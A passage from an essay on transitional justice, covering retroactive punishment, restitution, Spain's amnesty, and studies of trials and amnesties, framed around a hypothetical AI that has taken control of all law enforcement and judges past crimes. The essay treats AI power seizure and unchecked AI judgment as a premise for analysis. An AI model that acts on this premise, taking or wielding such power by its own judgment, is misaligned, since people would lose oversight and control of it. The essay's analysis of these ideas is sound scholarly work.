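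On either ground, a decree that let the general kill 300 prisoners at will would be a poor defence, because he had every reason to know that the killings were murder.

### When almost everyone is guilty

Factory farming is a much harder test. Suppose an AI correctly concludes that keeping and killing tens of billions of animals a year on factory farms is one of the worst things people have ever done. Under Radbruch's formula, it might then decide that the laws permitting these farms were intolerably unjust and had never been valid. By that reasoning, farmers, ministers and nearly everyone who had bought cheap chicken would have taken part in a crime.

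The border guards had much better warning than the shoppers that what they were doing was wrong. Every society they knew of, including their own, treated killing an unarmed person as murder in almost all circumstances. A shopper in 2026 lives among people who buy the same chicken and see nothing wrong with it. It would be unfair to punish her for not reaching a moral conclusion that most of her society hadn't reached either.

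This excuse has limits. Philosophers and campaigners have publicly condemned factory farming for decades, so many shoppers have heard the arguments and still buy its products. Slave owners had heard the abolitionists too, and few people now think the law of the time fully excuses them. But a person can deserve blame without being a fit target for punishment. If almost everyone is guilty, punishing them all would wreck the society, and punishing only a few would make them scapegoats.

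An AI could close the farms, look after the surviving animals and help farmers find other work without punishing anybody for the past. That would help animals far more than putting shoppers on trial. If it still penalised the owners of the largest farms, it should follow Hart's advice and admit that it was enforcing a new rule.

The greater danger lies in the word "intolerable", because Radbruch left the judge to decide when a law is that unjust. German judges in 1992 shared most of their moral beliefs with the public, which kept the exception narrow. An AI whose moral views differed sharply from everyone else's might find so many laws intolerable that little would remain of the rule. One safeguard is to allow retroactive punishment only for acts that people at the time widely recognised as grave wrongs. A court could then still punish the general but not the shopper. However, some terrible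 wrongs would go unpunished because whole societies failed to recognise them.

### Claims that changed circumstances may end

The objection to retroactivity applies mainly to punishment. A family that wants its land back is asking for restitution, and may not care whether anyone goes to prison. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the simplest argument for restitution in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people are entitled to what they acquired fairly from nature or received through voluntary transfers. If a holding's history includes theft or fraud, then under his principle of rectification we use the best available information to estimate what people would have owned without the injustice, and move holdings towards that. Nozick left the details open, but he admitted that rectifying large injustices might temporarily require a more extensive state than the minimal one he favoured.

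Even if an AI had complete land records and could trace every sale back to the original theft, it would still have to estimate what would have happened without the theft. Suppose soldiers seized a family's farm in 1876. If they hadn't, the family might have kept it, sold it in 1890 or lost it gambling. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that there is always a fact about what people would freely have chosen, and if there is no such fact, more data would not help the AI.

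Waldron also argues that a claim can end even when everyone agrees about the history, a view he calls the supersession thesis. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* explains that an arrangement that was unjust when people created it may later match what justice requires. In his best-known example, two groups live on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group starts using the other's waterhole without permission, which is unjust because it already has enough water. Then a drought dries up every waterhole but that one. The owners would now have to share it with the other group even if that group had never trespassed, so the group's use of the waterhole is no longer unjust.

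Waldron applied the thesis to the land that European settlers took from the Māori in New Zealand and from other indigenous peoples. In a similar example from the University of Graz, settlers unjustly seize land in 1865, but after population growth and environmental change, simply handing it back in 2016 might be unjust. By then, millions of people who took no part in the seizure may have nowhere else to live.

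The argument against evicting those people is strong, but it doesn't show that nobody owes anything. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) separates returning what someone took from making amends for having taken it. Changed circumstances can remove the duty to return it without removing the duty to make amends. In Waldron's own example, the intruders may now drink from the waterhole but could still owe the owners an apology for the earlier trespass. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) also argues, against Waldron, that redress is still possible. Others reply that if a government still denies an indigenous people authority over its territory, the wrong of 1865 continues, so no later event can have superseded it.

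Under the thesis, a further change in circumstances may also revive an old claim. When the rains return and the intruders' own waterhole fills up, the owners can fairly ask them to leave. Waldron's argument about land relies partly on scarcity. A powerful AI might make housing and food so plentiful that returning some land would leave nobody seriously worse off, which could revive claims that now look superseded. But an AI cannot make more of a particular valley, and people who grew up there may have nowhere else that feels like home.

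### Descendants and compound interest

The non-identity problem also complicates descendants' claims for compensation. Derek Parfit pointed out that if a couple had conceived at a different time, from a different egg and sperm, their child would have been a different person. A large injustice changes who meets whom and when they have children. If nobody had enslaved a woman's ancestors, her great-grandparents would probably never have met, and she would not exist. So it is hard to say that slavery made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

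One reply is that the descendant inherits a claim to the wages the slave owner never paid her ancestor, just as she would inherit any other property. Another, from the philosopher George Sher, is that each generation was wronged after it was born. Once the ancestor's daughter existed, she was worse off because nobody compensated her parent, and this failure wronged her. The same then happened to her own child. Each person's complaint is about something that happened during her own life, so it does not matter that she would not have existed without the original wrong. If the family later prospered for other reasons, the second reply weakens but the first still holds.

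Anyone who accepts an inherited debt has to decide how much it has grown. A sum *P* that earns interest at a rate *r* for *t* years becomes *P*(1 + *r*)^*t*. Over 150 years, one dollar grows to about 84 dollars at 3%, but only about 4.4 dollars at 1%. The table applies this formula to a farm worth $1,000 in 1876 and divides the total among 64 heirs, the number there would be if the owner and every descendant had two children for six generations.

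| Interest rate | Value after 150 years | Share of each heir |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,400 | $70 |
| 3% | $84,000 | $1,300 |
| 5% | $1.5 million | $24,000 |

A small disagreement about the rate therefore matters far more than any dispute about what the farm was worth. An AI could find out what land, bonds or bank deposits actually earned, but it would still have to choose among them. A family that saved everything might have earned 5%, while one that spent its income each year would have passed on much less. Waldron's doubt about what people would have chosen applies here, because the rate depends on those choices. A public body could reasonably pick a rate, explain why and apply it to everyone, but it should not claim to have discovered what the heirs are owed.

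In the general's case, these arguments apply only to property. Suppose his soldiers took the prisoners' houses and a refugee family later bought one in good faith. Evicting that family would be a new injustice, so the state should probably compensate the prisoner's daughter instead. She was alive when the soldiers killed her father, so the non-identity problem doesn't apply to her claim. No change in circumstances could make his murder something that justice now requires.

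### Spain's pact of forgetting

A society can also agree to leave the past alone even when the claims are valid and the culprits are alive. Francisco Franco won the Spanish Civil War in 1939 and ruled as dictator until he died in 1975. His government held more than 300,000 people in prison in the early 1940s, executed opponents and took property from supporters of the defeated Republic.

In October 1977, Spain's newly elected parliament passed an amnesty for politically motivated crimes. According to *Neither oblivion nor reconciliation* (Escobar Fernández, 2023), it covered rebellion, sedition and political violence by opponents of the dictatorship, and also crimes by officials and police against people exercising their rights. Opponents had marched for an amnesty because their own people were in jail, although earlier measures had freed thousands of them. But the amnesty also meant that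 nobody could try the men who had tortured opponents.

The main parties also had an unwritten agreement, the pact of forgetting, that went further than the law. They would not use the war and the dictatorship against each other, and for decades Spain had no truth commission and tried none of Franco's officials. Politicians had reason to be afraid, because the security forces were still loyal to the old regime and political violence killed 718 people between 1975 and 1982, 214 of them killed by the state. Officers attempted a coup in 1981. Both sides had also committed atrocities during the war, and many Spaniards felt some guilt about it. The pact had broad support for a generation, according to *Spain*, a summary by the International Commission on Missing Persons.

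But the silence affected the two sides unequally. Franco's government had dug up its own dead and reburied them with honours, while most of the Republican dead lay in unmarked mass graves, and agreeing to forget meant leaving them there.

In October 2000 the journalist Emilio Silva, whose grandfather was a victim, led an exhumation that prompted many more. Bianet's *Spain’s difficulties in facing Franco* (2026) credits Silva's articles with bringing the dead buried in ditches to international attention. The new campaigners were often victims' grandchildren, and they questioned how their parents had handled the past. Spanish courts had also begun to pursue crimes by foreign dictatorships, which made their inaction at home look odd.

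A 2007 law condemned the dictatorship's political punishments, widened benefits for victims' relatives and required the government to help find the missing, but it left private associations to do most of the digging. A second law, in 2022, made the state responsible for finding the graves, declared the sentences of Franco's courts illegal and created a special prosecutor's office. Parliament did not repeal the amnesty, as *Democratising and decolonising Spain* points out, so the amnesty remained an obstacle for the new prosecutors. Red Pepper reported that in September 2023, nearly 46 years after the amnesty, Julio Pacheco became the first person to testify in a Spanish court against the men he accused of torturing him under Franco.

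The 2022 law also allows fines for groups that glorify the dictatorship, but the authorities imposed only one in four years, and a court annulled it, according to Albin's *Una multa en cuatro años que anuló la justicia* (2026). Alberdi's *Memoria politikak* (2026) reports that the Spanish right is threatening to repeal the law.

Defenders of the pact can say that Spain became a stable democracy and that the quarrel over memory has divided it again. Critics answer that the silence only postponed the quarrel until most of the culprits and witnesses had died. Spain does show that people who agree to stay silent cannot bind their grandchildren to do the same. But we cannot tell from Spain alone whether forgetting helped, because nobody knows what trials would have done there. Comparisons across many countries are a better guide to the effects of amnesties.

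An AI that controlled enforcement would have no need to fear a coup, and that fear was Spain's main reason for the pact. The AI would also know more than Spain's politicians, who could leave the dead alone without knowing where most of them lay. If it knew where the daughter's father was buried and didn't tell her, it would be hiding the location of his grave from her.

The AI could instead keep quiet about a grave until someone asked. A daughter could then learn where her father is buried, and relatives who want to be left in peace would hear nothing. This would work well for a single grave. But if forty prisoners lie in the same pit, opening it for one family would bring the news to the families of the other thirty-nine, even if they hadn't asked.

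## How the prospect of later punishment affects people now

The general has no troops left, so he cannot resist the AI's decision about him. Other people who have committed serious crimes still command armies, run ministries or lead companies, and they may act differently if they expect a powerful AI to judge them one day. That expectation could stop someone from ordering a massacre, but it could also convince someone who has already ordered one that he must never give up power. International courts have faced this dilemma for decades with dictators and rebel commanders.

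### A ruler who could retire

Suppose a dictator is losing a civil war. Fighting on is worth 40 to him, allowing for the chance that he wins and the chance that he dies. A safe retirement abroad is worth 60, and punishment is worth minus 100. If he has ordered a massacre and faces a probability *q* of punishment once he leaves office, then stepping down is worth

60(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 60 − 160*q*.

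He steps down only if this comes to more than 40, so *q* has to be below 0.125, or one chance in eight.

Before the massacre, he has to choose whether to commit it. Suppose it would gain him 10 by terrifying a rebellious town. If he refrains, he can retire safely with 60. If he commits it and then retires, he gets 70 − 160*q*, which is less than 60 once *q* is above 0.0625, or one in sixteen. If he commits it and then fights on, he gets only 50.

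| Chance of punishment | Value of stepping down if guilty | Ruler considering a massacre | Ruler already guilty of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | Orders it | Steps down |
| 10% | 44 | Refrains | Steps down |
| 20% | 28 | Refrains | Fights on |

A 10% chance of punishment prevents the massacre without prolonging anyone's war. Raising the chance to 20% prevents nothing more but keeps the guilty ruler fighting.

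There may be no level of threat that works this well. A guilty ruler can always keep fighting, which is worth 40 to him, only 20 less than retiring, so the threat of punishment can never leave him more than 20 points worse off. If the massacre would gain him 30, even certain punishment after he left office would not deter him, and any chance of punishment above one in eight would only prolong the war.

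A court that first threatens punishment after a massacre can still deter rulers who have not yet committed one, but for the ruler responsible, the threat only makes leaving power more dangerous. If he already expects the heaviest possible penalty, he also has little reason to avoid a second massacre.

### Exile after Pinochet's arrest

In October 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, at the request of a Spanish judge. He was the first former leader to be arrested in a foreign country for international crimes. Until then, even very brutal rulers could retire abroad. Idi Amin, who was responsible for several hundred thousand deaths in Uganda, lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia.

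The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric used the arrest to test whether a greater risk of punishment keeps guilty leaders in power. In a draft, *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric, 2014), he counted leaders as culpable if their state's forces had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained campaign under their rule. His data had one entry per leader per year, 5,257 for 1960–1997 and 2,224 for 1998–2010. In the earlier period, culpable leaders went into exile about as often as other leaders. From 1998, they were about seven times less likely to do so than other leaders. Krcmaric's summary, *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, gives the published version's figure as about six.

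Leaders rarely go into exile, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The draft's margin of error runs from a 1.5-fold to a roughly 40-fold difference in the odds.

Krcmaric also looked at how long civil wars lasted, using 268 pairs of governments and rebel groups that began fighting before 1998 and 94 that began later. His estimates imply that, in the later period, a war was about half as likely to end in any given month if a culpable leader was in power. He found no clear difference in the earlier period.

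The end of the Cold War does not seem to explain these results, because he found no effect of culpability between 1989 and 1997 either. But countries also agreed to create the International Criminal Court in 1998, and Western governments were becoming more willing to intervene against brutal regimes. The data cannot separate the effect of Pinochet's arrest from the effects of other changes at about that time.

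Individual cases are harder still to interpret. Muammar Gaddafi turned down offers of sanctuary during Libya's civil war in 2011, and rebels killed him that October. Some commentators blamed his refusal to leave on the court's warrant for his arrest, but he had already vowed to die in Libya when the UN Security Council referred the case to the court.

Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) adds evidence that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from starting mass killings. His main example is President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who fled in 2014 when huge crowds demanded that he go. Krcmaric therefore thinks the same threat both prevents atrocities and prolongs wars. The retired American ambassador Joyce Leader, reviewing the book in *Consequences of the Threat of Prosecution* (2021), accepts this but does not think it justifies giving up on trials. She wants governments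 to work harder to prevent conflicts, so that fewer wars start in which a guilty leader can get trapped.

### Does the International Criminal Court prevent killing?

The International Criminal Court began work in 2002. It can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but it has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 countries with a history of civil war between 1989 and 2011. They estimated that a government whose country had joined the court deliberately killed about 47% fewer civilians than it would otherwise have killed. When the court took one more action a year, such as opening an investigation or issuing a warrant, governments killed about 43% fewer.

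Joining the International Criminal Court made more difference in countries that received a lot of foreign aid or had a growing number of human-rights groups. Jo and Simmons conclude that government leaders fear losing support as well as going to prison. This would help explain how a court that rarely catches anyone could have such a large effect.

But governments that already meant to kill fewer people may have been more willing to join. The effect remained when the researchers compared similar countries and controlled for democracy, current wars and earlier human-rights trials. They could not rule out a change in governments' intentions that their data did not record.

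The evidence on rebels is worse. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction after another political scientist, Michael Broache, found duplicate entries in their data. The findings on governments did not change, but the corrected figures imply that rebels killed about 70% more civilians in countries that had joined the court, although the researchers had expected them to kill fewer.

Jo and Simmons find it odd that critics call the court too weak to deter anyone but also blame it for frightening leaders into fighting on. That is a fair reply to critics who make both claims, but it doesn't answer Krcmaric, who thinks the court does frighten leaders. In the example above, the same 20% chance of punishment stops one ruler from ordering a massacre and another from retiring.

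Later research has not settled the matter. Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, reviews a study of African civil wars in which the court seemed to deter rebels but not governments, nearly the reverse of what Jo and Simmons found. Another study found signs that the court's involvement worsened sexual violence by government forces. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, atrocities and child recruitment increased around the time the court convicted one rebel leader in 2012, but violence declined when another surrendered in 2013.

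In his own analysis, Dancy finds less atrocity over time in countries whose citizens received more and longer sentences from international courts. He thinks the sentences work mainly by teaching people that such killing is intolerable, not by frightening them. If he is right, punishment could prevent some crimes even by people who never weigh the risks. But he measured prison sentences, so we can't tell from his results whether a public verdict against the general would have the same effect if he weren't imprisoned.

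### Amnesties and ways out

If fear of punishment keeps guilty people fighting, an amnesty should help them stop. Dancy's *Deals with the Devil?* (2018) tested this on amnesties that governments passed in civil wars from 1946 onwards. His summary, *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, counts 297 such laws, only 77 of which explicitly protected people who had committed serious human-rights abuses.

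Governments passed about 60% of the amnesties during the fighting. These did not make wars more likely to end, and the wars lasted longer. Dancy suggests that rebels saw these amnesties as a trick or a sign of weakness. Amnesties helped when governments passed them after the fighting had stopped, and they worked better as part of a peace agreement. But even then, amnesties for grave abuses had no measurable benefit.

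This fits poorly with the example of the retiring dictator, because people guilty of massacres should value an amnesty most. Dancy's explanation is that such an amnesty shows future rebels that they can commit atrocities without being punished. Another possible reason is that the guilty don't believe the promise. Governments may also offer these amnesties mainly in the worst wars. Dancy tried to correct for that, but 77 laws from very different wars are a small sample.

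Whether a guilty person has anywhere safe to go may matter more than the overall threat of punishment. The working paper *The Double Bind of International Justice* (Kim, 2026) studies rebel groups with bases in a second country. Wars ended sooner when only one of the two countries had joined the International Criminal Court. Kim argues that the rebels hurried to make a deal while they still had somewhere safe to go. When both countries had joined, wars no longer ended sooner, but Kim estimates that each group killed about 146 fewer civilians a year.

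Kim concludes that legal pressure can shorten wars or save civilians but rarely does both. However, Kim's figures imply that wars ended only slightly more slowly when both countries had joined the court than when neither had, though much more slowly than when only one had. So leaving no way to escape prosecution may lose the benefit of early deals without making wars much longer than they would have been with no court.

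*Crumbling Safe Havens?* (Kim, 2026) finds that rebels who face prosecution abroad are more likely to obtain amnesties for serious crimes at home. The international system has therefore encouraged some governments to grant amnesties, even though it was meant to end impunity.

### If people expected an AI to judge them

Nobody has tested how people would respond to the prospect of judgment by an AI, so we can only infer it from how dictators and rebels respond to the prospect of punishment. But a powerful AI might leave guilty people no safe country, and it could make punishment much more likely by proving crimes that courts today would never discover.

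The prospect of later punishment has a mostly good effect on people who have not yet done anything wrong. A young officer whose commander tells him to shoot prisoners might refuse if he expects an AI to read the order in twenty years and work out who obeyed it. But he may doubt that such an AI will ever exist, or expect it to have other priorities. He also knows that his commander can punish him much sooner for refusing.

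People who are already guilty would have a reason to stop the AI from gaining power. A minister who sold state contracts could vote against building the system or burn the files, as Myanmar's military already destroys digital records. The LessWrong post *Justice at the Singularity* predicts this kind of resistance. Other guilty people might try to control the AI themselves, which would be more dangerous. A company head who hid evidence that her model was unsafe might confess if she expected a fine, but if she expected to lose everything, she might rush to finish a more powerful model and make it loyal to her.

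The threat of later punishment would be weakest against the leader of a coup, because he would control the AI that was supposed to judge him if he won, and courts would probably punish him for treason under existing law if he lost. His engineers and officers are easier to deter, because they share the danger but may get little of the power. Promising leniency to the first of them who reports the plot would help. Competition authorities break up price-fixing cartels similarly, by sparing the first company that confesses.

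The resistance an AI meets would also depend on how many people it threatens. If it meant to punish every false tax return and every purchase of factory-farmed meat, most adults would have reason to fear it. If it punished only a short public list of grave crimes, with penalties fixed in advance, far fewer people would have a reason to fight it.

A government could also grant amnesty for crimes committed before a cut-off date and punish those committed after it. In the dictator's case, this would bring *q* down to zero for rulers who are already guilty and keep it high for those still deciding. The date would have to be in the past when the government announced it, or people would hurry to commit crimes before it. A cut-off would keep the general out of prison, though the AI could still publish the truth about him and open the graves. The amnesty might also lead people to hope for another,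 which is Dancy's worry about rebels.

The dilemma matters in the years before any AI controls all enforcement, when guilty people can still do a great deal of damage and have to guess how the AI will treat them. After that, nobody would gain anything by fighting on, so the dilemma would disappear.

### Why a threat may not be believable

Suppose an AI has taken power and can prevent every future massacre. If it cares only about results, it has little reason to punish anyone for past ones, because by then the threat of punishment has already worked or failed. A dictator who foresees this will not take the threat seriously. Ordinary courts mostly avoid this problem because there are always other potential offenders watching to see whether the courts carry out their threats.

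The solution is commitment, which means arranging in advance to carry out a threat or keep a promise even when doing so no longer seems worthwhile. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence. A legislature could pass a law requiring an AI to punish certain crimes, or its designers could build in a disposition to punish them. An AI with retributivist values would need no such arrangement, because it would see the crime itself as a reason to punish. So even someone who doubts that anyone deserves to suffer might want people to believe that the AI thinks criminals do.

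An AI that committed to punishing wrongs would have to punish people even when doing so was useless or cruel. The commitment would also deter only those who knew about it. No threat from a future AI could have influenced the general when he gave his order forty years ago, so making such threats credible today is a poor reason to jail him. Punishing him might make generals who are still in command take the AI more seriously, but it might also persuade the guilty ones to keep control of their armies.

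Some decision theorists argue that an agent should follow whatever policy it would have been best to commit to in advance, even if it never made that commitment. Roko's basilisk, which a LessWrong user called Roko described in 2010, depends on this kind of reasoning. The basilisk would punish people for failing to help create it rather than for wrongdoing, so its threat is a form of extortion, and an AI with good aims would have no reason to make it.

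The basilisk's threat is also weak on its own terms. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it exist any sooner. Nobody today can check whether it would carry out the punishment, and if people ignore such threats, the AI gains nothing from a policy of making them.

### Whether an amnesty could bind a stronger power

A promise of amnesty has the opposite problem, because the AI would have to hold back when it could easily punish. Exile used to solve this problem for dictators, because an opposition that took power could break any promise to the man it replaced but could not easily reach him in another country.

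Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted such a deal in 2003. He gave up power and moved to Nigeria, whose president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Krcmaric describes how Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then demanded that Nigeria give Taylor up, and how George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until it did. Nigeria gave way in 2006, and a UN-backed court later sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

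That court, the Special Court for Sierra Leone, also tried Sierra Leonean rebel commanders despite an amnesty in the country's 1999 peace agreement. The rebels had kept committing atrocities after signing it, and Lyons's *Ineffective Amnesty* (2012) gives this as one reason the agreement lost its force. The UN's envoy had also noted when he signed that the amnesty did not cover the gravest international crimes. Neither Nigeria nor Sierra Leone's government could bind more powerful outsiders who might later want a trial.

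An AI that controlled enforcement would be more powerful than any government that had made promises on its behalf. While it still needed people's cooperation, it would have a practical reason to respect an amnesty, because nobody would trust its later offers if it broke that one. Once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation, only its values would keep it from breaking the amnesty.

In principle, designers could give an AI those values and let outsiders inspect how they trained it. No dictator could inspect a human successor's motives this way. But developers can't yet reliably predict how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested, and a sudden gain in power is hard to test. A guilty ruler would therefore have good reason to doubt even an honest promise. Leaving the final decision to human courts might reassure him a little, provided the AI could not overrule them.

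An AI with good values would have to decide which amnesties deserve respect. Some rulers gave up an army in return for one, and people may be alive because they did. If a junta left office in exchange for a promise that nobody would prosecute its officers, the AI has a reason to keep that promise even though it could now safely break it. Other rulers pardoned themselves while they were still in power, as Pinochet's government did in 1978. If they gave up nothing for the pardon, the AI has no promise to keep.

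## Whether trials or amnesties keep the peace

An amnesty may persuade a junta to leave office, but its officers will still be there afterwards. They may be content with their safety, or they may decide that they could seize power again and go unpunished. A trial might deter them from a second coup or provoke one. Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about which is more likely.

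Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003), in *Trials and Errors*, warned that prosecuting abuses by universal standards "risks causing more atrocities than it would prevent". They pointed out that international tribunals had failed to stop further abuses in the former Yugoslavia and Central Africa. They thought amnesties and truth commissions had done better, largely because powerful people were willing to cooperate. Vinjamuri (2017) restates that they expected trials to backfire in countries with weak institutions and powerful "spoilers", people who can wreck a settlement that threatens them.

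Kathryn Sikkink, another political scientist, argued that trials reduce abuse. In work with Carrie Booth Walling and Hun Joon Kim, she found less torture and killing by the state in countries that had prosecuted officials for such crimes. She and Kim thought that trials deter officials by raising the risk of punishment and also teach people that abuse is unacceptable.

Both sides can cite Argentina, which put its former junta on trial in 1985. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the government then tried to limit the prosecutions. In 1986 it set a deadline for new cases against the military, but this only led people to file more. After threats against the government in 1987, it excused lower-ranking officers, and by 1990 Argentina had passed eight amnesties. Snyder and Vinjamuri could point to the threats, and Sikkink could reply that democracy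 survived and that courts later prosecuted hundreds of former officials. As with Spain, one country's history cannot settle the question, so researchers compare many countries.

### The largest database

*Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database* (Dancy, Thoms and colleagues, 2025) describes the most comprehensive collection of data for such comparisons. The database covers every country from 1970 to 2020 and has more than 400 measures of prosecutions, amnesties, truth commissions, reparations, vetting and UN investigations. Researchers can look up how many trials began in a given year, how many people the courts convicted and how senior they were.

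Only about 24% of the amnesties in the database forgave human-rights violations. Many of the others freed protesters or political prisoners, so a simple count of amnesties mixes very different acts. The database also has no systematic measure of whether trials were fair. Sikkink helped build the database, so one side of the dispute had a large role in producing the evidence, but the team publishes its records and code so that others can check them.

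Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice* reports findings on 99 countries affected by civil war. Other things being equal, ten trials for human-rights violations were associated with about a 25% lower probability that conflict would resume after ten years of peace. For example, if a country's risk would otherwise have been 20%, ten trials would be associated with a risk of about 15%. Reparations had a weaker association with a slightly more durable peace. Amnesties and truth commissions showed no link with renewed war.

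These results count against Snyder and Vinjamuri's warning, as does most other research. A review by IDOS, a German research institute, found that most statistical studies link transitional justice either to a more lasting peace or to no change. But it also found several studies in which amnesties reduced the risk of renewed war, except when granted for severe war crimes. Dancy's earlier work similarly found no measurable benefit from amnesties for grave abuses. The effect of an amnesty seems to depend on which crimes it forgives, and an average over all amnesties could hide that difference.

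### Trials and political division

Trials might affect more than peace. The same team found that countries with more human-rights prosecutions also had more political polarization and more restrictions on civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups.

*The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future* (López and Dancy, 2026) shows how this can happen in Guatemala. In 2013 a court convicted the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide, although a higher court soon overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Within weeks of the conviction, opponents of the trials had set up the Foundation Against Terrorism, which filed criminal complaints against judges, prosecutors and other officials and helped drive dozens of them into jail or exile. But prosecutions also brought people into politics on the other side. Corruption charges against President Otto Pérez Molina led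 to mass protests and his resignation, and a new party, Semilla, grew out of that movement. Its candidate, Bernardo Arévalo, won the presidency in 2023. Prosecutors then tried to annul the election, thousands of people protested, and he took office in January 2024.

López and Dancy examined every country that began a transition to democracy between 1970 and 2020 to see whether Guatemala was typical. As a country held more trials, more of its people became active in political associations, but its politics also became more polarized. Convictions were associated with more demonstrations for democracy and more activity by movements that opposed the political system. Neither trials nor convictions were clearly linked to judicial independence, fair elections or losing parties' willingness to accept defeat.

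*Transitional justice and the problem of democratic decline* (Dancy and Thoms, 2025) studied 118 periods of democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2023, and found that transitional justice went with stronger electoral and judicial institutions. This conclusion about institutions is more favourable than López and Dancy's, perhaps because Dancy and Thoms also looked at measures such as truth commissions and reparations, whereas López and Dancy looked only at trials. Dancy and Thoms think transitional justice might help prevent a full return to autocracy, but it did not prevent backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens democracy, especially by restricting civic associations.

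Democracies that broke down had held about two trials of state agents on average, compared with about sixteen in those that did not decline. But the failed democracies had much less time to hold trials, since they had lasted only 12 years on average and the others 26. They still held fewer trials per year, though a few countries with very many trials can distort such averages.

### Amnesties and political freedom

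In a 2019 study using an earlier database, Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues found a benefit from amnesties that did not appear in the newer work on civil war. They studied 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. Of these, 66 led to at least one prosecution of state agents for earlier abuses, and 41 had an amnesty protecting such agents. Twenty-eight had both, and 32 had neither.

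The researchers first tested Snyder and Vinjamuri's warning by checking whether governments or armed groups killed more civilians in the year after new prosecutions, and found that they did not. In transitions that involved civil war, amnesties were associated with fewer killings, but the evidence was weak and came from only 23 transitions.

The researchers then used two scales to look at longer-term changes in rights. The first, from 0 to 8, measured how well people were protected from political imprisonment, torture, unlawful killing and disappearance. The second, which they adjusted to the same range, measured freedoms such as speech, assembly, religion and voting.

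| Event | Protection from state violence | Civil and political freedoms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prosecutions | About 0.3 points better | No clear improvement |
| Ten guilty verdicts | About 0.6 points better | At most a weak improvement |
| One amnesty | No clear change | About 0.14 points better |
| Start of a civil war | About 1.4 points worse | 0.4 to 0.5 points worse |

Trials seem to make officials less willing to use violence. The researchers attribute the amnesty result to governments facing fewer threats of coups and rebellions after forgiving their former enemies, which gives them less reason to ban parties or restrict protest. Both effects are small compared with the damage of a civil war. On these figures, one more prosecution, such as the general's, would be associated with an improvement of about 0.03 points, which is too small to justify jailing him.

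### Combining trials with amnesties

If trials reduce violence and amnesties protect freedom, a country might do best by using both. Olsen, Payne and Reiter had already argued for this in *Does Transitional Justice Work?* (2009), after studying 91 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2004. Neither trials alone nor amnesties alone were associated with better human rights or stronger democracy, and truth commissions alone were associated with worse results. Countries improved when they combined trials with amnesties, whether or not they also had a truth commission.

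A country can come to combine trials and amnesties, which Olsen and colleagues call a "justice balance", in two ways. When a dictatorship collapses, its officials are usually too weak to threaten the new government, but trying all of them would cost too much, so the government prosecutes some and grants amnesty to the rest. When a dictatorship negotiates its exit, the new government may need to grant an amnesty first and hold trials years later, once it is secure.

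The evidence for the balance is thinner than it looks. In Latin America, the three researchers' main example, eight of 19 transitions included human-rights trials, and seven of those eight also had amnesties, leaving only one case of trials without an amnesty. All three researchers later worked on the 2019 study, which retested the idea and found no sign that trials and amnesties strengthen each other. Where there were more amnesties, trials were associated with slightly smaller gains in protection from violence.

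### Junior and senior defendants

The World Bank's *Transitional justice, the rule of law, and conflict recurrence* draws on a study that the same three researchers worked on. The study separated trials by the rank of the accused and looked at whether violence returned within three or five years of the end of a conflict. Trials of low- and mid-level offenders were associated with a rate of renewed conflict about 70% lower, and trials of high-ranking people with a rate about 65% higher. If 20 in 100 countries would otherwise have gone back to war, those figures would mean about 6 with trials of lower-ranking offenders and 33 with trials of high-ranking ones. Amnesties and truth commissions showed no effect.

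The researchers suggest that trials of lower-ranking offenders remove potentially violent people and deter others. When a leader goes on trial, his supporters may believe that the court is persecuting their whole group, which makes it easier to mobilise them for another war. Snyder and Vinjamuri feared something similar, although this applies only to some trials.

The World Bank study was about the first few years after a war, when a leader's followers may still have weapons. Trying the general forty years later, when he has no troops, is very different, so the study's finding about senior defendants is not a strong reason to leave him alone.

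### Why the studies disagree

The main results fit together better than they first appear to, because the researchers asked different questions.

| Study | Cases | Result for trials | Result for amnesties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Rights | 99 countries affected by civil war | Less renewed war | No link with renewed war |
| World Bank | Countries in the first years after conflict | Less renewed war after junior trials, more after senior ones | No link with renewed war |
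| Dancy and colleagues, 2019 | 111 transitions to democracy | Less state violence | More political freedom |
| Olsen and colleagues | 91 transitions from authoritarian rule | Benefits only with amnesties | Benefits only with trials |

An amnesty could calm the army enough for the government to allow a free press, yet leave violent policemen in their jobs. It would then improve political freedom without reducing torture, and we could not infer from either result whether war was more likely to return. Estimates of how often war returns also depend on how renewed war is defined. *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?* (Jarland, Nygård and colleagues, 2020) finds that about half of all conflict episodes recurred, but that only about 35% of pairs of opponents fought each other again. *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* considers only comprehensive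 peace agreements and finds that three in four kept the peace between their signatories.

The length of the period studied also matters. *Conflict Recurrence and Postconflict Justice*, a 2017 paper by Cyanne Loyle and Benjamin Appel, found that the benefit of amnesties for peace grew over time, according to Peters and Esala's review of 16 studies of renewed war. A study of the first three or five years could miss such a benefit. But this cannot explain why the TJET team found no benefit from amnesties over longer periods. The kinds of amnesty each study counted may explain more of that difference.

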